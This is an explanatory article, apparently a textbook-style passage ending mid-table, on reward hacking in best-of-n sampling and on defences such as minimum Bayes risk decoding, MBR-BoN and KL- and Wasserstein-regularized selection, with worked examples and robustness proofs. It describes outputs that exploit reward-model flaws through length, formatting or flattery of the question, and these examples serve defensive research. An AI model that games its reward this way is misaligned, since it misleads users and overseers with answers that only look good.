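# Proximity-regularized best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding as defences against reward hacking

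## Best-of-n sampling and how it selects bad answers

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. For each prompt, the model produces several answers, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The method works well when the scores are accurate, but when they are not, it tends to pick answers that the scoring model overrates, and this can get worse as the number of answers grows. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. Proximity regularization, one family of proposed remedies, favours answers close to what the language model usually produces.

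### The selection rule

The reference model is the language model that produces the answers. It draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt usually yields a different answer each time. The *n* answers drawn for one prompt form the sample pool.

The scoring model is a reward model, typically a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number instead of text. It learns from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to get the higher scores. Best-of-n then returns

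$$y_{\text{BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} R(x, y),$$

which means the answer *y* in the sample pool *Y* with the highest score *R* for the prompt *x*. Nothing in the reference model changes, so the method also works on a model that outsiders can query but not modify. The price is the computing time for *n* answers where one would otherwise do.

The score *R* is a proxy reward. It only estimates how good an answer is, from a limited and inconsistent set of human judgements. An answer that scores highly because of an error in the reward model is an exploit.

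Researchers need some measure of true quality to study exploits, but asking people to judge every answer is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, an approach that many later experiments have copied. The gold model labels the proxy's training data, then gives each answer the proxy selects a score, called the gold reward. This makes the gap between the proxy and gold rewards easy to measure, but the gold model has errors of its own, and people might still dislike an answer that it scores highly.

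### Why the highest score misleads

An answer's score is its quality plus some error. The errors may cancel out over all answers, but not among the top-ranked ones, which usually rank highly partly because they are good and partly because they are overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. A very large error is unlikely in a pool of two answers, but there is a fair chance of at least one in a pool of a thousand.

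Overestimation makes the selected answers worse as *n* grows when bad answers have more erratic scores than good ones. If the score errors are similar in size for both, a larger pool still yields better answers, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest.

Suppose that half of a model's answers to some question are correct and that the reward model gives each of them a 6. Wrong answers usually get a 3, but one wrong answer in fifty has some feature that earns it a 9. On average this reward model is quite good, with a mean score of 6 for correct answers against 3.12 for wrong ones. Best-of-n returns a correct answer whenever the pool has at least one correct answer and no 9, which gives these chances of success:

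| *n* | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% | 74% | 93% | 85% | 53% | 28% | 0.6% |

At first the main danger is that the pool contains no correct answer, and more samples quickly remove that danger. After that, extra samples mostly raise the chance of drawing a 9. The average proxy reward of the selected answer keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

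Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out the general case for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. If scores follow bell curves, and correct answers have a higher average score but wrong answers have a wider spread, accuracy first rises with *n* and then falls towards zero. Whether a second sample helps depends on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Accuracy at large *n* depends on the few highest scores among correct answers and among wrong ones. A reward model can therefore do well on pairwise tests and still be unreliable for picking the best of a thousand answers.

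Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, say that reward models can be fooled by formatting and other surface patterns that they learn in training and that need not accompany correct reasoning. Length probably fools them too. In an experiment by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, answers from the plain model averaged 278 characters, while those picked by best-of-n averaged about 570 at *n* = 16 and about 700 at *n* = 128. Their human annotators preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. A reward model trained on such judgements can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and picking the highest-scoring answer then selects strongly for length.

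### Evidence that more samples can hurt

AlpacaFarm also provided an early demonstration that best-of-n can go wrong. Dubois and colleagues simulated human annotators with 13 differently prompted language models. Real annotators are inconsistent, so the team flipped a quarter of the simulated judgements at random before training a reward model on them. They then measured how often the simulated annotators, without the flips, preferred the best-of-n answer to one from an older OpenAI model. This win rate rose until *n* was about 16 and then fell.

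With no flipped labels, the win rate kept climbing. The team tried noise levels of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced a decline. The simulation by itself is therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is. But the same rise and fall appeared when real people supplied the judgements. Their judgements are noisy too, since a single annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. Best-of-n was still worth using. With a reward model trained on human judgements, best-of-16 won 51% of human comparisons, against 44% for the plain model.

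Too little training data can have the same effect as noise. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, trained small proxy reward models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of AlpacaFarm's human preferences. Both the proxies and the gold model came from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, but the gold model was nearly three times larger and was trained on all 9,600 preferences. The rank correlation between proxy and gold scores for the same answers, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 for the three proxies, with a wide spread around each figure. Gold reward rose with *n* up to a point and then fell, and where training data were limited the decline began beyond *n* = 32. These proxies were very weak, so the experiment provides little evidence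 about how a good reward model would behave.

More training data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, pools of up to 8,192 answers and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach by tuning *n* grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The decline also appears when answers are checked against known solutions instead of graded by another model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues saw the accuracy of best-of-n peak at 79.3% and drop to 71.5% at *n* = 512.

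In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues reported the problem in simulated robot control in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. They studied a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, the network proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and a physics simulator predicted where each would lead and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately made this simulator inaccurate, in one version by adding random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. They then rescored every chosen movement with an accurate copy of the simulator.

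As *n* grew, best-of-*n* increasingly selected movements whose scores were too high. In a task with a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen movements from 0.12 to 0.20, while their accurate reward fell from just above zero to just below it. The researchers also tried choosing only among movements with no predicted safety violation. The number of chosen movements that still broke a safety constraint rose from 95 at *n* = 5 to 161 at *n* = 75. Part of that increase may be due to the exclusion of 268 decisions at *n* = 5 that had no candidate predicted to be safe. But counts for two other kinds of simulator error also rose, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, even though the number of decisions hardly changed for those.

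The overall results are much milder. Across all 60 test cases and the three kinds of error, the share of attempts that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% with a single sample to 47.0% with 75. An accurate simulator would have raised it to 49.8%. The steep declines, such as a fall from 82% to 70% between *n* = 30 and *n* = 75, come from groups of tasks that Khattar and colleagues picked out after seeing the results. On average, the faulty scores eliminated about half of the improvement best-of-n could have produced, and in some tasks much more.

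### Staying close to the reference model

Developers met the same problem earlier, when they trained language models to maximize a reward. The usual precaution there is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the new model's answers. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the reference model π_ref, which measures how differently they assign probability to the same outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the new model puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. A larger regularization strength β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

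The penalty is used because a reward model is most reliable on the sort of answers it saw in training. Yu and colleagues likewise attribute the failures of best-of-n to the selected answers becoming less typical, and their scores less reliable, as *n* grows. Evidence for the penalty is mixed, however. In a summary post on their gold-model experiments, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues wrote that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not change how much gold reward the model had at a given distance from its starting point. In that setting, the penalty limited how far the model moved, and stopping the training earlier would have had much the same effect.

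Keeping *n* small is a crude way to keep best-of-n close to the reference model. Best-of-n can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model produces a certain exploit once in 10,000 answers, best-of-16 returns it at most once in 625 prompts on average. The formula researchers conventionally use for the KL divergence from the reference model, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, gives about 1.8 at *n* = 16 and 5.9 at *n* = 1,024. But the *n*-fold limit applies to every rare answer, including the excellent ones that are the reason for drawing many samples. As Jinnai and colleagues note, a small *n* therefore keeps the output close to the reference model at the expense of improvement.

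A finer safeguard would measure how typical each answer is. An answer's probability under the reference model seems the natural measure, but it depends heavily on exact wording. For example, Jinnai and colleagues note that KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as two entirely different outputs.

Text embeddings avoid this difficulty. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows *a* and *b*:

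$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two versions of "Yes I will do it" should give a result close to 1.

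With a similarity measure, we can estimate what a typical answer looks like from the sample pool, without access to the model's probabilities. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the answer that most resembles the rest of the pool, and MBR-BoN, proposed by Jinnai and colleagues, adds this resemblance to the proxy reward. Either rule should work against an exploit that appears once in a hundred samples and reads unlike the others. However, an exploit that reads like an ordinary answer with some flattering formatting might go undetected, and a rare answer that is better than the rest would be penalized for being unusual.

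## How the similarity-based rules work, with a worked example

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does not use a reward model. Under MBR-BoN, which does, an unusual answer can still win, but it needs a higher reward than a typical answer would.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample *n* answers to the prompt from the reference model.
2. Compare every answer with every answer in the pool, using a utility function *U* that gives a higher number to more similar texts.
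3. Average the utilities of each answer. This average is its MBR score.
4. Return the answer with the highest MBR score.

In symbols, with *M* for the MBR score and *Y* for the sample pool,

$$M(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y'), \qquad y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} M(y).$$

The candidates and the texts they are compared with could come from two separate samples, but according to *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), it is common to use one set for both. Each answer is then also compared with itself. With cosine similarity, this adds 1/*n* to every score and does not change the ranking.

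The name "minimum Bayes risk" comes from statistical decision theory. Suppose we have to choose an answer without knowing which answer would be ideal. A utility function measures how good our choice would be for each possible ideal answer. In decision theory, the best choice is the answer with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these utilities weighted by how probable each ideal answer is. Bayes risk is the expected loss, so minimizing it leads to the same choice as maximizing expected utility.

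Nobody knows the true probabilities of the ideal answers, so MBR decoding uses the reference model's distribution instead and estimates the average from samples. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024), a paper on translation, states the underlying assumption that the model reliably approximates what human translators would write. The same assumption applies to a chatbot. If most of its answers to a question contain the same mistake, MBR decoding will probably return an answer with that mistake.

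An unbiased estimate of the expected utility requires samples drawn directly from the model's own distribution, as *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) points out. Many systems restrict the sampling instead. Jinnai and colleagues, for instance, let the model choose each next piece of text only from the most likely options that together carry 90% of the probability. A high MBR score then means that an answer is typical of what the model produces under those settings.

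Speech recognition was one of the first uses of MBR decoding in language technology. A conventional recognizer returned the transcript to which it assigned the highest probability. *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) describes MBR recognizers that improved on this by rescoring a list of candidate transcripts. In the same year, Kumar and Byrne applied the method to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, with loss functions that ranged from comparing strings of words to comparing grammatical structure. They described the result as a consensus translation that is "closest on average to all likely translations" (quoted in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, 2021).

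These early systems mostly chose from lists of highly probable candidates. The version that draws random samples appeared with neural translation, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020). "MAP decoding" means looking for the most probable output. Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) recount in *MBRS* that, with neural models, a more thorough search finds more probable translations but often worse ones, including empty texts, repeated phrases and copies of the input. One reason to expect better from MBR decoding is that a model may spread its probability over so many translations that none stands out by its own probability, though some still resemble many of the others. The 2020 experiment used 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, an automatic translation score, as the utility function. The results were promising, but the method was not yet finished.

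The choice of utility function determines what counts as typical. Suppose *U* is 1 for two identical texts and 0 otherwise. An answer's expected utility is then its probability, so MBR decoding becomes a search for the most probable output. This utility would be useless for a pool of long answers, because each would match only itself and score 1/*n*. If instead *U* is 1 whenever two solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same result, MBR decoding becomes a majority vote. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that several newer methods are special cases of MBR decoding, although their inventors did not mention it. For open-ended answers, Jinnai and colleagues used the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings.

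### Adding the proxy reward

MBR-BoN keeps the MBR score but adds the reward model's opinion:

$$y_{\text{MBR-BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \left[ R(x, y) + \beta\, M(y) \right].$$

With β = 0, the second term disappears and the rule is ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, differences in reward matter less, and in the limit the rule is MBR decoding. Some papers call the combined rule RBoN-WD because Jinnai and colleagues derived the MBR term from a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

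Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas MBR-BoN also depends on how far apart they are. If we double every reward, best-of-n picks the same answers, but MBR-BoN needs twice the β to do so. A value of β that suits one reward model may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect on either rule.

### A pool of five answers

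Suppose someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, and the reference model produces five answers. A, B and C recommend much the same treatment in different words. D gives vaguer advice. E offers no advice but praises the question at length, which exploits the reward model's learned tendency to overrate praise. The table gives invented similarities between the answers, the resulting MBR scores, and the proxy rewards.

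| | A | B | C | D | E | MBR score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.34 | 2.4 |

Each MBR score is the average of the five similarities in its row. For A this is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2)/5 = 0.68.

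Best-of-n returns E, which has the highest reward. MBR decoding returns A, which has the highest MBR score, even though B and C both have higher rewards than A. What MBR-BoN returns depends on β. The next table gives the proxy reward plus β times the MBR score, with the winner in bold.

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.68 | 4.40 | 14.60 | **28.20** |
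| B | 1.60 | 2.26 | **4.90** | **14.80** | 28.00 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.84 | 4.40 | 14.00 | 26.80 |
| D | 0.50 | 1.06 | 3.30 | 11.70 | 22.90 |
| E | **2.40** | **2.74** | 4.10 | 9.20 | 16.00 |

For any β between 2.5 and 30, MBR-BoN returns B, which neither of the simpler rules returns. As intended, similarity rules out E, and the reward model then determines the choice among answers so alike that similarity hardly distinguishes them. If the reward model correctly ranks B above A, MBR-BoN gives the best result of the three rules. With β below 2.5 the exploit still wins, and above 30 the reward no longer affects the choice.

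### The break-even value of β

The limits of 2.5 and 30 come from a simple calculation. Let *e* be the exploit and *y* some other answer. MBR-BoN prefers *y* when

$$R(x, y) + \beta M(y) > R(x, e) + \beta M(e).$$

Moving the rewards to one side and the MBR scores to the other gives

$$\beta > \frac{R(x, e) - R(x, y)}{M(y) - M(e)},$$

as long as *y* has the higher MBR score. In words, β must exceed the exploit's reward lead divided by its similarity gap. For B against E, this is (2.4 − 1.6)/(0.66 − 0.34) = 0.8/0.32 = 2.5. The other answers overtake E later: C at 4, A at about 4.1 and D at about 8.6. One answer is enough to defeat the exploit, so the lowest of these values is the one that counts. The upper limit follows from the same formula, with B in the place of the exploit. B leads A by 0.6 in reward and trails it by 0.02 in MBR score, and 0.6/0.02 = 30.

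These numbers depend slightly on whether the average includes each answer's comparison with itself. Some programs might leave it out and divide by *n* − 1. In a pool of five, this makes every similarity gap a quarter larger and lowers the exploit's break-even value from 2.5 to 2.

A reward model can overrate an answer by any amount, but cosine similarity only runs from −1 to 1, so an exploit that is overrated enough can win at any fixed β. If E's reward were 10 instead of 2.4, B would win only for β between 26.25 and 30. If E's reward were above 11.2, B would not win at any β. As β increased, the rule would switch directly from E to A, the answer that MBR decoding would have returned anyway. This matters for large pools, because the reward lead of the most overrated answer tends to grow with *n*.

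An exploit that reads like an ordinary answer is also harder to remove. Suppose E gave the usual advice with some praise around it, so that its similarity was 0.7 to A, B and C and 0.5 to D. Its MBR score would rise to 0.72. The other answers' scores would also rise, B's to 0.76, but the gap between B and E would shrink from 0.32 to 0.04. With the same rewards, the break-even value of β would rise from 2.5 to 20. If the exploit were at least as typical as every other answer, none of them would have a higher MBR score, so even an infinite β would not reliably remove it.

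The formula does not include true quality. If E were the only answer with a treatment that works, rather than an exploit, and the reward model scored it highly for that reason, the numbers would be the same and any β above 2.5 would reject the best answer in the pool. MBR-BoN therefore helps only to the extent that high-scoring outliers are more often exploits than unusually good answers.

### KL-regularized best-of-n

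There is a more direct way to carry the penalty from reinforcement learning over to best-of-n. KL-regularized best-of-n, or RBoN-KL, returns

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y} \left[ R(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbb{1}_y \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}_y$ stands for a model that always gives the answer *y*. Because such a model puts all its probability on one answer, the KL divergence has a single term, −log π_ref(*y* | *x*). The rule therefore adds β times the logarithm of the answer's probability to its reward. It needs no comparisons between answers, and the reference model has already computed the necessary probabilities while sampling.

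With β = 0, this is again best-of-n. With a very large β, it returns the most probable answer in the pool, which is the MAP rule that MBR decoding was meant to improve on.

The most probable answer tends to be a short one. A language model computes a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments), and each extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of one half, the logarithm of the answer's probability is about −14 for 20 tokens and −139 for 200. At β = 0.01, the shorter answer would have an advantage of about 1.25 reward points, regardless of content.

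*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in answers from Mistral 7B, a small open language model. The correlation between an answer's length and its probability was −0.88 for AlpacaFarm's instructions, −0.92 for prompts about harmlessness and −0.85 for prompts about helpfulness. Probability had little correlation with quality as scored by the gold reward model (−0.22, 0.09 and −0.10, respectively). The KL penalty's preference for short answers might help correct a reward model that overrates long ones, but it penalizes necessary explanation as well as padding, and a direct penalty on length would be simpler.

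The KL penalty also varies widely between answers. Jinnai and colleagues estimated the KL divergence for 128 answers to a single prompt and got values from 627 to 5,870. At β = 0.001, the penalties for the two extremes would differ by more than five reward points, and at β = 0.0001 by about half a point. An average cosine similarity can vary by at most 2, so a β of 0.001 would shift the comparison by no more than 0.002. When Ichihara and colleagues tuned the KL rule, the best β was the smallest they tried, 0.0001, for all 15 combinations of prompts and reward models. This suggests that the penalty did more harm than good in their experiments, and that an even smaller β might have worked better.

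KL divergence depends on exact wording, as the example of "I will" and "I'll" showed, so it also penalizes advice more heavily when the model words it in many ways. Suppose the model gives two pieces of advice equally often, but words the first in ten equally likely ways and the second always in the same way. Each version of the first then has a tenth of the probability of the second, so its penalty is higher by β × log 10, or about 2.3β, although the advice is no less typical. Under MBR-BoN, the ten versions would instead raise one another's MBR scores.

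The KL rule also requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. In Jinnai and colleagues' own tests, it improved on best-of-n only marginally.

### Computing cost

Every answer is compared with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of *n*. If the utility function gives the same result in both directions, a pool of 128 answers needs 8,128 comparisons and a pool of 1,024 needs 523,776, which is about 64 times as many for eight times the answers. This growth matters more for utility functions that run a large neural network on every pair than for those that count shared words, which takes almost no time.

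Cosine similarity is much cheaper. The embedding network reads each answer once, and a comparison then only involves multiplying two lists of numbers. Even that step does not have to be quadratic. Suppose we first scale every embedding to length 1. The denominator of the cosine formula is then 1, which leaves only the numerator, the dot product of the two embeddings. If *e*ᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*, its MBR score is

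$$M(y_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_i \cdot e_j = e_i \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\right) = e_i \cdot \bar{e}.$$

The second step works because summing a vector's dot products with other vectors gives the same result as summing the other vectors first and then taking one dot product. So a program can compute the mean embedding ē once and take one dot product per answer. The amount of computation grows in proportion to *n*, and the scores do not change.

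The equation also shows that MBR decoding returns the answer whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the pool's mean embedding. It cannot return the average itself, since nobody knows how to average texts into a new text. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes an exception for outputs with a suitable structure, where a program can calculate the best compromise directly, even if it is not one of the samples.

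Jinnai and colleagues describe quadratic computing time as a critical limitation that MBR-BoN inherits from MBR decoding, but it hardly mattered with their cosine utility. For a pool of 128 answers on an Nvidia T4, an older and fairly slow chip, sampling took 134 seconds, computing the rewards 0.1 seconds and computing the MBR scores 2 seconds. The similarity term added about 1.5% to the running time. Their sampling software was not built for speed. Faster software would increase the similarity term's share, but generating the answers would probably still take the longest.

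For other utility functions, averaging can still work as an approximation. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) tested it in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* with COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. COMET turns each text into an embedding, then computes a score from the embeddings using further layers. Because those layers do more than add and multiply by constants, scoring a translation against the average embedding differs somewhat from averaging its scores. With 1,024 samples per sentence, the shortcut cut the average time for the whole translation from 27.9 seconds to 5.9. Quality on a separate automatic measure fell from 74.93 to 74.67. Beam search, a standard way to look for a probable translation, reached 73.17, so the shortcut kept about 85% of the improvement over beam search.

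A single average can be too crude when the samples fall into several distinct groups. In *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) sorted the embeddings into 64 clusters and compared each candidate with the centre of each cluster. This made calculating expected utility 5.7 times faster, with almost no loss of quality when all the candidates came from one translation model. When they combined candidates from several models, the clusters improved the result slightly, while a single average made it worse.

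Neither shortcut works for a utility function that has to read both texts together, because there are no separate embeddings to average. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* proposes scoring only some of the pairs and estimating the rest from regularities in the table of scores. Another option is to compare all candidates with a few samples, drop those unlikely to win, and use the remaining comparisons on the others. For MBR-BoN, this pruning would have to take the rewards into account, because an answer with no chance of the highest MBR score can still have the highest total.

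## What the mathematics guarantees, and under which conditions

Jinnai and colleagues proved that MBR decoding returns the answer closest to the sample pool in Wasserstein distance. This justifies calling the MBR score a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but it does not show that the penalty removes exploits. Ichihara and colleagues came closer to showing that by proving theorems about errors in the proxy reward, but those theorems concern a randomized selection rule.

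### The distance from one answer to the pool

A transport plan lists how much probability to move between each pair of answers in order to turn one distribution into another. Let μ_ij be the amount that goes from answer *y*ᵢ to answer *y*ⱼ, and let *C* be the cost of moving one unit. The Wasserstein distance between distributions *P* and *Q* is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\mu} \sum_{i,j} \mu_{ij}\, C(y_i, y_j).$$

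The amounts cannot be negative. Those leaving *y*ᵢ must add up to *P*(*y*ᵢ), and those arriving at *y*ⱼ must add up to *Q*(*y*ⱼ).

Finding the cheapest plan usually takes some computation. MBR decoding avoids it because *P* is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on a single answer *y*. *Q* is the sample pool, with 1/*n* on each answer. Every answer in the pool has to receive 1/*n*, and all of it has to come from *y*, because no other answer has any probability to give. Only one plan does this, so there is nothing to minimize, and the distance is simply the average cost:

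$$W(\mathbb{1}_y, Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} C(y, y_j).$$

If the cost is the cosine distance, 1 − cos, this average equals 1 − *M*(*y*). The answer with the highest MBR score is therefore the one with the smallest distance. The same substitution turns best-of-n with a Wasserstein penalty into MBR-BoN, because

$$R(x, y) - \beta\, W(\mathbb{1}_y, Y) = R(x, y) + \beta M(y) - \beta,$$

and the last β is the same for every answer. Jinnai and colleagues stated the proposition for any utility function by setting the cost to −*U*. A negative cost looks odd, but it does no harm. Adding a constant to all costs raises the total of every plan by that constant, since a plan always moves one unit of probability altogether.

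In the five-answer pool of the previous section, the distances from the pool are 0.32 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.36 for C, 0.44 for D and 0.66 for the exploit E. Even A has a nonzero distance, because no single answer can match a varied set. Picking one of the five at random would give a distance of zero. MBR decoding finds the most representative single answer, but its output is much less varied than the reference model's.

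The pool is a sample, so the distance to it only estimates the distance to the reference model. With cosine similarity and 128 answers, the standard error of an MBR score is at most about 0.09. Jinnai and colleagues contrast this with KL divergence. When KL divergence is estimated from samples alone, the number needed for a reliable lower bound grows exponentially with the divergence. This matters when a service hides the model's probabilities, since otherwise a program can calculate the KL penalty exactly.

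The proposition holds for any pool, even one full of nonsensical outputs. A theorem about reward hacking also needs an assumption about the reward model's errors.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

Ichihara and colleagues made such an assumption for what they call stochastic regularized best-of-n. Instead of choosing an answer directly, this method looks for a probability distribution π over the pool that maximizes

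$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x, y)] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where *D* is either the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance. It then draws an answer from π. With KL divergence, the best distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β).

The theorems describe this as a game. We choose π, and an adversary who knows our choice then changes the rewards to make the result as bad as possible, within certain limits. Maximizing the regularized reward turns out to be the same as preparing for the worst that the adversary can do. For KL divergence, Ichihara and colleagues took the result from a 2022 paper by Brekelmans and colleagues:

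$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\Delta R}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \Delta R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta R(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

Here Δ*R* is how much the adversary lowers each reward. If the adversary changes nothing, the sum is exactly 1, so lowering one answer's reward requires raising another's. A single answer's reward can fall by at most β log(1/π_ref(*y*)). With β = 2.5, that is about 4 points for an answer with probability 1 in 5 and about 17 for one with probability 1 in 1,000. The KL version therefore guards against larger overestimates of the reward for rare answers, regardless of their content.

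For the Wasserstein distance, Ichihara and colleagues' own theorem gives

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\Delta R}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \beta \Delta R] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\Delta R(y) - \Delta R(y')| \le C(y, y').$$

This limit depends on the answers' meaning, not their probability. The reward errors of two answers can differ by at most β times the distance between the answers, so the adversary must give paraphrases similar errors. Real reward models may not satisfy this condition, since a flattering opening sentence or a change of formatting could change the score a lot while barely changing the embedding.

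We can rewrite the objective to see what it guarantees. Let *R*′ = *R* − βΔ*R* be the true reward. The objective then equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R] + \min_{R'} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R'] \right).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is the smallest improvement over plain sampling from the reference model that the limits allow. The stochastic Wasserstein rule maximizes this guaranteed improvement. The maximum is never negative, because setting π to the reference distribution gives zero.

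Ichihara and colleagues warn that these guarantees do not directly apply to the deterministic rules, which practitioners tend to prefer and which include MBR-BoN. They also did not check whether the errors of real reward models stay within the limits. If the proxy reward is already accurate, guarding against the worst case makes the selection needlessly cautious.

A weaker guarantee does carry over: MBR-BoN returns the single answer with the best worst case. This follows because the penalty equals the adversary's damage for each distribution separately, including point masses. But that answer's worst case, unlike the best distribution's, may be well below that of plain sampling.

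### Cosine distance and the triangle inequality

The Wasserstein theorem has a gap when *C* is the cosine distance. Its proof uses duality, which replaces the minimum over transport plans with a maximum over functions. The theorem uses one function for both distributions. This requires the cost to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and cosine distance does not satisfy it.

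Suppose the pool consists of three answers whose embeddings lie at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and we always select the one at 0 degrees. The cosine distance is 1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the outer two, although the two steps through the middle add up to only 0.59. The selection's Wasserstein distance to the pool is (0 + 0.29 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.43. But the theorem limits the difference in errors to 0.29 between neighbours, and so to 0.59 between the outer answers. The adversary's damage per unit of β is then only (0 + 0.29 + 0.59)/3 ≈ 0.29.

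The result about point masses still holds because its proof uses only the transport plan. The robustness guarantee also holds, as an inequality. The penalty is at least as large as the damage the adversary can do, so the improvement calculated from it remains a valid lower bound. But the rule may be more cautious than necessary and may miss the distribution with the best guarantee.

An exact duality exists for any cost, but it needs two functions. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give it as

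$$W(P, Q) = \max_{\phi, \psi} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[\phi] + \mathbb{E}_Q[\psi] \;:\; \phi(y) + \psi(y') \le C(y, y') \right\}.$$

This version still has an adversary, but it can apply different changes to the selected answers and the reference model's answers, so we can no longer interpret the result as a single true reward that scores both. Another solution is to use a cost that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the angle between two embeddings, although this could change which answer counts as most typical.

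### The stochastic rule on the five-answer pool

The distances in the five-answer pool satisfy the triangle inequality, so the Wasserstein theorem applies to it exactly. Each answer starts with a fifth of the probability. Because the final distribution is unconstrained, we can move each fifth separately, sending it to the answer with the highest reward after subtracting β times the distance. The table gives these values for β = 2.5, with the best in each row in bold.

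| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | To E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
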